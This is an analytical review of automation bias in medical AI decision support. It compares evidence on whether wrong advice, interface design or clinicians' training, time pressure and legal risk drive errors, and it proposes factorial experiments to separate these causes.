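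The FDA considers how software presents its advice when deciding whether to regulate it as a medical device. Under a 2016 US law, some software that advises clinicians is exempt from the device rules if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and do not have to rely primarily on them. In 2022 guidance, the FDA warned that automation bias is more likely when software gives a single answer instead of a list of options, and when the decision is urgent. It also asked developers to explain the software's purpose, data, logic and limitations in plain language. The guidance gave companies a reason to offer several options and show their evidence. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its position, saying it did not intend to enforce the device rules merely because software gives one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate.

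The FDA's test is whether a clinician *can* review the evidence, but an emergency doctor with two minutes for a patient may never open a link to a ten-page explanation. Toro-Tobon calls the assumption behind clinician review fragile, because doctors already short of time and attention would have to catch the errors of complex systems. Toro-Tobon also argues that the assumption shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. Kostick-Quenet and Gerke would return some of that responsibility to developers by having them test whether doctors actually review the evidence.

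### Limiting damage and causing it

Wrong advice does damage only if it reaches a clinician, so the damage requires both the advice and an interface that delivers it. Defenders of the view that wrong advice is the main cause can answer that a design only limits damage that wrong advice has started, but this shows that wrong advice is necessary without showing that it matters more than the interface.

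Supporters of the interface view reply that designers can change an interface, but nobody can eliminate an AI's errors. The second claim is hard to dispute in medicine, where two patients with the same symptoms and test results can have different diseases. But developers can still reduce errors. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10 cases out of 100, and doctors follow the wrong advice in six of those. Halving the number of wrong answers would leave about three mistakes. A new display that halved the share of wrong answers doctors follow would also leave three.

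Unlike the better AI, the new display would slow doctors down in all 100 cases, including the 90 where the advice was right, and it might lead them to reject some of that good advice. If this caused four new mistakes, the display would have caused more errors than it prevented. A checklist or warning therefore needs testing on correct advice as well as wrong advice.

Kostick-Quenet and Gerke write that not only interface design but also training, supervision and the way teams pass on information may reduce over-reliance. They add that a medical board reviewing an AI's prediction together may question it more than a doctor reading it alone.

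## The view that users and their working conditions are the cause

The user view starts from cases where people respond differently to the same prediction on the same screen, as a medical board and a lone doctor can. If some clinicians accept wrong advice and others reject the same advice in the same display, the difference must come from the clinicians, their working conditions or chance, not from the advice or the display. Chance alone could account for much of the variation between individual doctors in Goddard's prescribing experiment, so it is more useful to compare groups, such as novices and experts, or the same people with and without a deadline.

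### Novices and experts

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, the experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues cited in the sonographers' review, also tested whether experience protects against automation bias. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of a purported AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

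Inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced readers all chose the right category about 80 percent of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct, but their accuracy fell to 19.8, 24.8 and 45.5 percent, respectively, when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that made a finding look more suspicious than it was. They averaged 4.0 on the team's scale for this tendency, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers.

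The gap of 26 points between the least and most experienced readers must come largely from the readers. But it does not show that experience protects people from bad advice, because nobody read the mammograms without AI. The team acknowledged this limitation, according to Diagnostic Imaging. If inexperienced readers working alone would have rated 40 percent of the 12 mammograms correctly, and very experienced readers 66 percent, then the wrong suggestions lowered each group's score by about 20 points, and the experts did better only because they were better radiologists. The equal scores with correct suggestions don't rule this out, since a correct suggestion can raise a weak reader's score to that of a strong one.

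*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study of brain scans, did include a baseline. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 scans, once with AI and once without. On some scans the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Without AI, the three experience groups called these scans unremarkable about equally often. With the false marks, the inexperienced readers did so much less often, while the very experienced readers' rate did not change.

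| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly with a correct suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly with a wrong suggestion | Brain scans called unremarkable without AI | Brain scans called unremarkable with a false AI mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

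Because the groups started out equal, they differ in excess error, which is the evidence needed to support the user view. But there were only nine readers, three at each level, so one unusually stubborn or suggestible reader could change a group's result considerably.

The 2025 X-ray study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, offers similar evidence from more people. Of its 94 participants, 54 were students, and wrong feedback reduced the students' accuracy by twice as much as it reduced accuracy across all participants. If both groups received wrong feedback about equally often, the 40 qualified radiographers must have lost almost no accuracy on average. But each participant saw only three examinations, so the estimates for both groups are rough.

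### Training in the medical task

Years in a job are a crude measure of what someone knows. Kücking, Hübner and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, looked instead at specific training, and removed time pressure, heavy workload and a complicated screen so that differences between users would stand out. They asked 133 nurses and 77 physicians in Germany to decide from photographs of chronic wounds whether the skin at the wound's edge was macerated, meaning softened and swollen by long contact with fluid. Participants judged six images without help and then six with an AI recommendation. Half of the recommendations were wrong, and the researchers did not tell participants that they could be.

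Participants without certified wound-care training agreed with 45.8 percent of the wrong recommendations, and those with it agreed with 29.1 percent. ("Not sure" counted as half an agreement.) A difference of 12.5 points remained after the researchers adjusted for profession, age, gender, opinion of the system and score on the first six images. Physicians' agreement rate was 9.1 points lower than nurses' after the same adjustment, but only about 2 points lower before it. Unexpectedly, women agreed less than men.

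These agreement rates overstate excess error because they include mistakes that staff would have made without AI. A later study by the same group, *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* (Kücking, Hübner and Busch, 2025), gives a rough baseline. In it, 481 health professionals judged 30 wound images without AI. Those with a formal qualification in wound care or dermatology were wrong on 15.0 percent of the images, compared with 26.8 percent for those without. If the same error rates applied to the earlier study, excess error would be about 14 percentage points for trained staff and 19 for untrained staff, a gap of 5 points compared with 17 in agreement.

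That calculation uses a baseline from other people and other images, and the images on which the AI failed may have been harder for humans too. The researchers' own adjustment for skill suggests that more of the gap remains, but they measured each person's skill with only six images, too few to remove its influence completely. Training in the task seems to protect people partly by making them better at it, and perhaps also by making them more willing to disagree with the AI.

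In the larger study, qualification and confidence in one's own diagnoses predicted accuracy, but years of work did not. *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026), a third wound study, reports that longer experience did predict accuracy, this time among 223 physicians and nurses who had AI recommendations. Perhaps experience helps people judge advice more than it helps them judge wounds. The two samples also differed, so the different results may have nothing to do with the AI.

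Whatever the exact size of the effect, it creates a problem for hospitals because, as Kücking and colleagues point out, non-specialists have the most to gain from such a system and are also the most likely to follow it when it is wrong. Limiting the AI to wound specialists would prevent many of the errors but also lose most of the benefit.

### Who makes the error and why anyone does

The 2026 wound study contains the best evidence against the user view. Kücking and colleagues analysed 1,338 decisions and compared the effect of correct and incorrect advice with the effects of the clinicians' characteristics. Correct advice multiplied the odds of a correct decision by ten, while high diagnostic skill multiplied them by only 2.44, longer experience by 1.89 and a relevant qualification by 1.40. Trust in AI, age and profession had no significant effect.

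An odds ratio of ten is large, but it applies to the odds of being right, not the probability. A clinician who is right half the time when given wrong advice has even odds, and ten times those odds is ten to one, or a 91 percent chance of being right.

A supporter of the user view can object that the study varied the advice more than the users, which affects how strong each factor looks. The advice ranged from entirely right to entirely wrong, while every participant was a physician or a nurse. A study that compared first-year students with wound specialists, using advice of more mixed quality, might rank the factors differently. The odds ratios also measure accuracy in general. They show that skilled clinicians make more correct decisions, but the dispute is about whether bad advice harms skilled clinicians less than others. To answer that, the investigators would have to estimate how skill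 and the correctness of the advice interact.

Even with better statistics, comparing users can explain who makes the error without explaining why anyone does. If every reader in Dratsch's experiment had been as susceptible as the inexperienced group, there would have been more errors, but differences between readers would have explained none of them. As it was, even the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. A theory that users are the cause has to explain this shared weakness as well as the differences between readers, and one way to do so is to look at the conditions in which they all work.

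### Time pressure

Hospitals are busy, and clinicians in a hurry presumably check less. The tumour-cell experiment tested this. In each of its two rounds, pathologists made 20 estimates, half of them under a ten-second countdown. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) published the first results, and the 2026 paper extended the analysis of the same 28 people. The investigators used a working AI and planted no errors. The AI was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial mistakes on the others.

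Negative consultations were equally frequent with and without the countdown, occurring in 19 of 280 estimates in each condition. Rosbach and colleagues argue that the countdown made them more serious, because the final estimates in those cases were on average 27.8 percentage points from the truth with it and 19.4 points without it. With 19 cases in each condition and a wide spread within each, chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

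The evidence that time pressure increased reliance is firmer. For each image, the investigators calculated how far the pathologist's estimate had moved from the unaided answer towards the AI's. A score of 0 meant the pathologist ignored the AI, and 1 meant the pathologist fully adopted its estimate. The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant rise. A pathologist who first estimated 20 percent and then saw an AI estimate of 40 percent would typically settle on about 29.6 percent without the countdown and 30.8 percent with it.

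The team calls this anchoring. Moving halfway towards advice can be reasonable, since averaging two independent and equally good estimates usually gives a better one. But the pathologists also moved towards the AI when its estimate was worse than theirs, although they moved less, so they had some sense of when to discount it.

Other studies cited in the paper disagree about the effect of time pressure. One study outside medicine found that people depended more on automation when time was short, and another found that they depended on it less. Both results are plausible, because someone in a hurry can save effort either by taking the computer's answer or by sticking to an opinion they already hold. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias in pathologists by making them stick to their opinions. The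 pathologists did follow the AI more closely when it matched their own earlier mistake, but the countdown weakened this tendency and increased their overall reliance on the AI.

AI may often confirm mistakes that physicians have already made. The same paper cites an experiment on predicting repeated ear infections, in which almost no physician revised a wrong diagnosis after the AI had confirmed it. Those cases made up two-thirds of all the errors. The AI did not cause these mistakes, but its agreement may have given physicians less reason to check their diagnosis.

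A ten-second timer is a poor substitute for hospital working conditions. Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists usually feel pressure from the number of specimens waiting, and that lost sleep and friction with colleagues add to it. The experiment included none of these conditions, and it is still largely unknown how well pathologists check AI conclusions at the end of a ten-hour shift.

People can also check less carefully when they have no deadline. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study that tracked radiologists' eyes. When the AI wrongly gave a mammogram the all-clear, the median share of cancers that the radiologists found fell from 71 to 39 percent, and they looked at the cancers less often and for less time. This result fits the user view and the wrong-advice view equally well, because the radiologists checked less,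 but the AI's output led them to do so.

### Confidence

The pathologists who felt surer of their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, though the effect was at the edge of statistical significance. More experienced pathologists also relied on it less. The estimated difference between those with under five years of experience and those with over 15 was about 0.18 on the scale from 0 to 1, but only two of the 28 pathologists were in the lowest experience category.

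By contrast, the surer pathologists felt of an AI-assisted estimate, the closer it tended to be to the AI's. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that feeling reassured may increase dependence, but the reverse is just as plausible, since agreeing with a second opinion makes most people feel surer. The direction of cause is also unclear in the 2024 wound study. Participants who rated the system as more useful had agreed with more of its wrong recommendations, but they gave their ratings after using it.

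*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* helps separate changes in radiology residents' ratings of mammograms from changes in their confidence. Residents who changed a rating after seeing the AI's output gave varied reasons, and some said that it had pointed out something they had missed. When they changed only how confident they were, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. A changed rating can reflect a second look at the image, but a change in confidence alone may be mere reassurance, which leaves a doctor with little reason to check further.

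The confidence a doctor reports before seeing the AI's advice is partly a sign of skill, as it was among the 481 wound-care participants, but confidence reported afterwards may reflect little more than the advice itself.

### Why AI training may not protect

A common response to these problems is to teach clinicians about AI. The best-known reason to doubt that this is enough is a trial by Qazi and colleagues, in which doctors who had been taught about AI still did worse when its advice contained errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the harm without removing it.

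More generally, training doctors about AI is unlikely to help much, because a course can teach a doctor that a model is wrong in one case out of ten, but not whether it is wrong in the case she is looking at. If she responds by trusting every answer a little less, she will reject some good advice along with the bad. To calibrate her trust, she must recognise the particular errors, and in a wound photograph or a mammogram that takes knowledge of wounds or mammograms. This may be why certified wound-care training, which has nothing to do with computers, made a difference in Germany. A course also doesn't give doctors more time to check.

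Some researchers recommend training clinicians to use AI, on evidence that cannot support the recommendation. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested software that underlines signs of autism in a child's medical notes and suggests whether the child meets the diagnostic criteria. They gave 21 clinicians, ten of them still in medical training, four real cases each, two with the software and two without. When the software was right, 69 percent of the trainees' decisions were correct, but when it was wrong, none were. Fully trained clinicians were correct 56 percent of the time when the software was right and 67 percent when it was wrong.

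The trainees' score of zero rests on only four decisions, and coin tosses would get all four wrong one time in 16. The fully trained clinicians' 67 percent is four correct decisions out of six. Six of the ten decisions made with a wrong suggestion concerned one child, whose notes accidentally included a sentence stating that the child had autism. On that case, the fully trained clinicians were right in two of four decisions with the software's wrong suggestion and in neither of two without any suggestion, but these numbers are too small to show that wrong advice helps experts.

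Leroy and colleagues say that the software should come with training in AI to reduce automation bias. None of their participants had any formal education in AI, so the study cannot show whether such training would have helped. The results are weak evidence for the pattern found in the larger studies, that people who know less about the medical problem rely more on the software. Expertise may also have a drawback, since the fully trained clinicians did no better with correct suggestions than with wrong ones and may have been ignoring good advice.

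### Agreeing with the AI as self-protection

Some clinicians may follow wrong AI advice without believing it, because agreeing is safer for them, whether or not it is safer for the patient. Toro-Tobon's endocrinologist risks a lawsuit if she overrules the AI's warning about the nodule and turns out to be wrong. If she orders the biopsy, she can say that she acted on the warning.

Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, described experiments in which researchers led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University gave mock jurors an invented malpractice case. A radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and the patient suffered permanent damage. When the AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9 percent of the jurors sided with the patient, compared with about half when the AI had missed it too, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists,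 study finds* (2025). In a second case, about a missed lung cancer, 78.7 percent took the patient's side if the AI had caught it.

Agreeing with the AI protects radiologists less than these numbers suggest. For the lung cancer case, AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that 65.2 percent of jurors sided against the radiologist when no AI was involved, and practically the same share, 63.5 percent, did so when the AI had also missed the cancer. Jurors sided against the radiologist more often when the AI had found the cancer that the radiologist missed.

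In both cases the AI raised an alarm and the doctor dismissed it. A radiologist who knew of these results would therefore have a reason to act on alarms she thinks are false, but little reason to accept an all-clear she doubts. The likely result is what Bernstein calls defensive medicine, in which doctors order extra scans and examinations mainly to avoid blame. Ordering an extra test is a commission error if the alarm was false and the test served no medical purpose. The experiments offer no comparable explanation for omission errors.

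Jurors became more lenient when they learned how often the AI was wrong. In the lung cancer case, support for the patient's side fell from 78.7 to 73.1 percent once jurors knew what share of the AI's alarms were false. When the AI had also missed the cancer, and jurors knew how often its all-clears were wrong, support fell from 63.5 to 56.4 percent. The order of work also mattered. *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (Penn State Health News, 2026) describes a study, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, in which the AI correctly marked a scan as abnormal but the radiologist again missed the bleed. AJMC (2026) reports that jurors were less likely to side with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan first without AI and then again with it than if there had been a single reading. A hospital could adopt that routine if its radiologists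 have time to read scans twice. It would also have to decide whether to keep the AI's result on file, since a lawyer can use a disagreement between the AI and the radiologist only if there is a record of it.

A doctor who defers for legal reasons is not showing automation bias. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 2 percent chance that a shadow the AI flagged is cancer, considers a further scan pointless at that level of risk, and orders it because she fears a lawsuit. She has judged the evidence correctly, without giving the AI's opinion too much weight, and then added a consideration unrelated to the patient's health. In the records, her decision looks the same as that of a colleague who believed the AI. It would also look like the strong kind of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues define, because she knew the contrary evidence.

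The distinction matters because the usual remedies wouldn't change her decision. She doesn't need a course on AI, and a clearer display would only confirm what she already thinks. Fewer false alarms would help, but they would also make dismissing any remaining alarm harder to defend before a jury. A different legal risk would change her decision. Bettelheim reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws that protect clinicians when AI products harm patients. Such a law could backfire if it covered doctors who followed wrong AI advice but not those who overruled AI advice in good faith, because it would make following the advice even safer legally.

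It also complicates Dratsch's advice, given in an interview with RSNA, that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can reduce automation bias. Accountability gives a doctor a reason to check the AI's conclusion if she is judged on whether the diagnosis is right, but a reason not to check if she is judged for departing from the AI.

Nobody in the mammography, pathology or wound studies risked a lawsuit, so those experiments could not detect much deliberate deference. Clinicians may therefore follow wrong advice more often at work than in a study. The juror experiments don't show whether they do, because they measure jurors' opinions of doctors rather than doctors' behavior. To find out, researchers would have to ask doctors for their private opinion of a case as well as their recorded decision, and vary the legal risk while keeping the AI's advice the same.

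## How an experiment can separate the causes

Wrong advice, the interface and user practice can all contribute to a single mistake. A simple formula shows how they combine:

extra wrong decisions = number of cases × AI error rate × excess error

The number of cases is how often clinicians use the AI, and the AI error rate is the share of those cases in which its advice is wrong. Excess error is the increase over the baseline error rate. Even for the same AI, it depends on the interface and on who is using it.

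People who blame wrong advice would reduce the AI error rate. Those who blame the interface would reduce excess error by changing the display, and those who blame users would reduce it through training, better checking habits or more time. The terms of the formula don't match the three views perfectly. Changing the AI to make its mistakes more obvious, but no less frequent, would also lower excess error. An interface that withheld doubtful advice would lower the share of cases in which clinicians see wrong advice.

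The formula leaves out the mistakes that correct advice prevents.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a hospital uses an AI on 1,000 scans, and the AI is wrong on 100 of them (10 percent). Doctors working without AI would misread 20 of those 100 scans. When shown the AI's wrong advice, they misread 60 on screen A and 45 on screen B, so the excess error is 40 percentage points on screen A and 25 on screen B. The table gives the number of extra wrong decisions with this AI and the number expected with a better AI that is wrong half as often.

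| | Screen A | Screen B |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong in 10% of cases | 40 | 25 |
| AI wrong in 5% of cases | 20 | 12.5 |

If the hospital starts with screen A and the original AI, halving the AI's errors prevents 20 mistakes, and switching to screen B instead prevents 15. Doing both prevents 27.5 mistakes, not 35, because the better AI gives fewer wrong answers, which leaves fewer mistakes for screen B to prevent. How much of that total is credited to each change depends on which comes first. If the hospital changes the screen first, the screen prevents 15 mistakes and the better AI another 12.5. If it improves the AI first, the AI prevents 20 and the screen another 7.5.

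The example assumes that doctors are just as likely to follow a wrong answer from the better AI.

### Why neither cause has a fixed share

Either an AI that was never wrong or an interface that kept wrong advice from misleading anyone would prevent all 40 extra errors. We could therefore attribute 100 percent of the harm to either the AI's mistakes or the interface.

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, an essay on genes and environment first published in 1974, Lewontin (2006) uses two builders to show when an outcome can be divided between its causes. If both lay bricks, counting the bricks shows how much of the wall each man built. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks would be absurd. Some causes work like the two bricklayers. Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, gives the example of a particle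 pulled by both gravity and electricity. Physicists can ask which contributes more to its acceleration because they can calculate each force separately and add them. Wrong advice and a bad screen are more like bricks and mortar, because their effects multiply.

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they divide a disease among its causes. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* cites estimates of the share of oesophageal cancer deaths due to each of five risk factors, including smoking and alcohol. The shares add up to 115.8 percent, even without counting other causes.

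*Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows how such shares can be made to total 100 percent. In the data it uses, the risk of lung cancer was 0.12 percent for people exposed to neither smoking nor asbestos, 0.95 percent for smoking alone, 0.67 percent for asbestos alone and 4.51 percent for both. If neither exposure ever prevents cancer, about 85 percent of the cancers in the last group would not have occurred without smoking, and about 79 percent would not have occurred without asbestos. Because these percentages total more than 100, Luo and colleagues split responsibility equally whenever both exposures played a part. Smoking then gets 51.8 percent, asbestos 45.6 percent and other causes the rest.

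The rule is reasonable, but the data don't require it. Luo and colleagues cite a British case in which the Supreme Court assigned full responsibility for a cancer to workplace asbestos exposure, although it had raised the risk by only about 18 percent. A court needs a rule because it has to assign liability to someone, but a hospital trying to prevent mistakes only needs to know what each available change would achieve.

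On that reading, the main cause can be identified, but only relative to a stated set of feasible changes. Screen B cuts excess error by three-eighths, from 40 points to 25. A more accurate AI therefore prevents more errors than screen B only if it cuts the AI error rate by more than three-eighths, from 10 percent to below 6.25 percent. If a developer can do that, wrong advice is the main cause for the developer, though not for a hospital that can change only the screen. The answer can also change when a new option becomes available, even though the original mistakes stay the same. If a designer produced a screen C on which doctors misread only 30 percent of the scans with wrong advice, it would prevent 30 of the 40 extra errors, while halving the AI's errors would prevent 20.

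### A design that varies everything

To compare feasible changes, researchers need to know excess error under different conditions. They can find it with a factorial experiment, which tests every combination of several factors. Four factors would cover this dispute:

| Factor | Versions |
|---|---|
| Advice | None, correct or wrong |
| Stated source of the advice | AI or colleague |
| Interface | Screen A or screen B |
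| User practice | Judging first or seeing the advice first |

Multiplying these gives 24 combinations, but some make no sense, because without advice there is no source to name and nothing to display. That leaves 16 combinations with advice, plus a group without any. It would be worth splitting that group in two. Half would answer once, and the other half would answer, review the case and then give a final answer, which would show how often people change their minds without advice. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, used this kind of review in an experiment with 240 trainee teachers, who judged classroom scenarios with or without AI recommendations.

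Every case should appear with correct advice for some participants and wrong advice for others. Otherwise the wrong advice may by chance fall on the harder cases, and errors caused by the difficulty will look like effects of the advice. Yan used two versions of the materials, so that a scenario with a good recommendation in one version had a misleading recommendation in the other.

Several studies have used parts of this design. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues varied the stated source of advice. Humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher varied the order of work by showing 19 veterinary radiologists an AI's findings either at the start or after a provisional decision.

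Researchers can randomly assign a screen, a deadline or an order of work, but not 15 years of experience. They can only compare people who have that experience with people who don't, and the two groups may differ in other ways.

### What the results would mean

A factorial experiment estimates main effects and interactions. A main effect is the average difference one factor makes across all versions of the others. An interaction means that the effect of one factor depends on another.

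For automation bias, the interactions matter more than the main effects. Suppose screen B makes doctors more sceptical of everything the AI tells them. It lowers their error rate by 15 percentage points when the advice is wrong and raises it by 15 points when the advice is right. If half the advice in the experiment is wrong, these changes cancel out and the main effect of the screen is zero. Only the interaction between interface and advice would reveal them.

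All three views predict more errors with wrong advice than with no advice, so that result alone doesn't favour any of them. Comparing the size of the increase across conditions can help separate them. If it is about equal on both screens and in both orders of work, that supports the view that wrong advice is the cause. If it is much smaller on one screen, that supports the interface view.

A much smaller increase when doctors judge first would support the user view, though supporters of the interface view could claim the result too. Judging first is a change in practice if the doctor chooses to read the scan before opening the AI's report, but a change in the interface if the software hides the report until she has entered an answer. The experiment can measure the effect of the order, but which view the result supports depends on whether the doctor or the software would have to enforce that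 order.

Varying whether doctors are told that advice comes from an AI or a colleague tests whether they defer to machines in particular. If they follow the same wrong advice more often when they think it comes from an AI, something about machines adds to the harm. If the stated source makes no difference, the result fits the explanation that Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu proposed for the Pakistani trial, that inaccurate information misleads people whoever supplies it. The researchers would also have to compare how often doctors follow correct advice from each source. If doctors follow an AI more than a colleague whether the advice is right or wrong, they trust the AI more in general, which may be reasonable if its advice is usually better.

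The three factors can also interact. Screen B might show a warning that helps only doctors who judge the case before seeing the AI's answer, because only they have their own answer to compare with it. The benefit would then come from the combination of screen and doctor, and it would be pointless to divide it between them.

The size of each effect also depends on what the researchers chose to compare, as in the 2026 wound study, where the advice varied more than the users did. Lewontin makes this point about the standard statistical method for dividing variation among causes. A factor can seem unimportant because it has little influence or because it hardly varied in the sample, and the method gives the same result in both cases. An experiment with two nearly identical screens would show almost no effect of the interface, but that result would apply only to those two screens.

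### Missing baselines and the wrong control

Most experiments are much simpler than this, and some of the shortcuts distort the results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI. Only 13 analysed correct and incorrect advice separately, which is necessary to calculate excess error.

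An experiment also needs a baseline for how often doctors reach the AI's wrong diagnosis without seeing it. In Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The AI suggested diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors saw them in only 140. When the AI was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its suggestion in 56.9 percent of cases if they could see it and 40.4 percent if they couldn't. Most of the agreement would probably have occurred anyway, since the doctors and the AI heard the same misleading symptoms. Running the AI in the background, with its suggestions hidden, provides this baseline with little extra work.

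Using correct advice as the control doesn't isolate the harm from faulty advice, because the difference between the two conditions also includes the help that doctors would have got from correct advice. The trial by Qazi and colleagues has this limitation.

### Too many errors or too few

In the invented example, when the advice is wrong, doctors err in 60 percent of cases with screen A and 45 percent with screen B. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers need about 170 decisions with wrong advice on each screen. If the AI is wrong in 10 percent of cases, that means about 1,700 cases per screen. Testing whether screen B's advantage disappears when doctors judge each case before seeing the advice would take about four times as many cases, and more still if decisions by the same doctor tend to be alike.

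Even when an AI is often wrong, an experiment may include too little wrong advice to measure its effect precisely. In the study by Cusacovich and colleagues, the AI was wrong in 98 of 260 consultations. After statistical adjustment, the estimated excess agreement was 17 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8, so the result is compatible with either no harm or a great deal of harm.

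Researchers often plant far more errors than a decent system would make, because this makes excess error easier to measure. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, an experiment on chest X-rays, the AI was wrong in 6 of 24 trials, and in Yan's experiment it was wrong in half. Planting errors also inflates the total number of extra errors. With an AI that was wrong half the time, the formula gives 200 extra errors on screen A instead of 40. A reader can correct for this by taking excess error from the experiment and the AI error rate from clinical practice, but only if excess error is the same at both error rates. It may not be, because participants who notice that an AI is often wrong may become warier of it than clinicians who rarely see it fail.

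The mammography experiment by Dratsch's team used a simulated AI. Sánchez makes the related point that it showed how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, not how they respond to a product in use.

Planted errors must also be believable, or clinicians will reject them at once and the experiment will understate the harm. But if the errors are so subtle that no expert could catch them, it will overstate the harm. The chest X-ray experiment reversed the correct recommendation on selected images, aiming to make the error plausible enough to need checking. Yan asked seven experts to rate each misleading recommendation on a five-point scale. The final set averaged 4.36 for how wrong the recommendations were and 4.31 for how plausible they looked.

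Researchers can't assign real AI errors to cases at random. An AI may fail on a scan because the image is blurred or unusual, which also makes it harder for doctors to read. Studies that use real errors therefore especially need a baseline of how doctors read the same scans without AI. Twelve of the 45 studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues used simulated AI instead. This gave the researchers control over the errors, but simulated AI may not behave as a real system would.

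### Asking for a first judgement

Excess error shows that wrong advice did harm, but not that clinicians gave the advice too much weight. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) suggests a stricter test. Researchers compare the results of people's decisions with the best results possible from combining human and AI predictions, and with the results of following only one of the two. To do this, they need to know what each person would have predicted before seeing the AI's recommendation.

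An experiment can ask people for their own judgement before showing them advice, but asking changes what they do next. Himmelstein and Budescu, in *The Effect of Explicit Prior Judgment Elicitation on Belief Change*, call this a "treatment-like effect". When people estimated the calories in food, those who hadn't stated a first estimate gave advice more weight. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* found that people's judgements in a legal task were more accurate when given before they saw wrong AI advice than when given afterwards.

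Making a judgement before seeing advice doesn't always make people more independent of it. *Pushing away from representative advice* (2015) reports five studies in which people who saw the advice before forming an opinion adjusted away from it, so fewer of their estimates ended up close to it. Researchers therefore can't assume the direction of this effect when they correct for it.

Negative consultations require an initial answer, so a study that counts them measures automation bias only among people who have already committed to one. This is a serious problem because the rate could be quite different in a clinic where the AI's result is on the screen from the start.

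Measuring excess error avoids the problem if a separate group provides the baseline, since nobody has to answer twice. Himmelstein and Budescu propose leaving the question out and estimating the missing first judgements statistically. They have applied this method to estimates of calories and probabilities, so it needs more testing before anyone relies on it for diagnoses. The factorial design includes the question as a factor, so the experiment can measure its effect. Even in this design, the two orders may differ in other ways. Yan points out that trainee teachers who judged first also had to produce an answer of their own and may have felt committed to it, so the experiment can't show which of these protected them.

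### Whether reliance is worth measuring

Researchers usually measure how far people follow an AI by whether they agree with its advice, whether they change their minds or how much weight they give the advice. For numerical estimates, researchers usually calculate this weight from how far someone moves towards the AI's estimate, as in the tumour-cell experiment. Rosbach and colleagues explain that this score is undefined when the AI's estimate equals the person's own. It therefore can't capture the effect of an AI confirming a mistake the doctor has already made.

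They also describe a version of the score that always falls between 0 and 1 but ignores the direction of the change. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20 percent tumour cells and the AI estimates 40 percent. She scores 0.25 whether she moves up to 25 percent or distrusts the AI and drops to 10 percent.

*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task are poor measures of whether an AI is useful in medicine. Most studies treat the clinician's choice as accepting or rejecting the advice, although clinicians often follow part of it or take an idea from it. Studies also tend to show the AI's prediction at a fixed point in an artificial routine, while a hospital might use the same AI as a bedside alert or to sort patients by urgency. Doctors might trust an alert in the laboratory,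 but it would not help them in a hospital if it arrived after they had ordered the treatment.

Sivaraman and colleagues point out that the AI's task is usually only part of the clinician's. Suppose an AI wrongly flags a shadow on a lung, and the doctor agrees and orders a follow-up scan, which is clear. An experiment that ends with the diagnosis records a commission error, but the patient has only had one unnecessary scan. Sivaraman and colleagues add that wrong advice might improve the outcome by prompting a useful test or an earlier appointment. It could also make the outcome worse, for example if the next step were surgery. The formula counts all these errors equally, so a change that prevents the most errors may not prevent the most harm.

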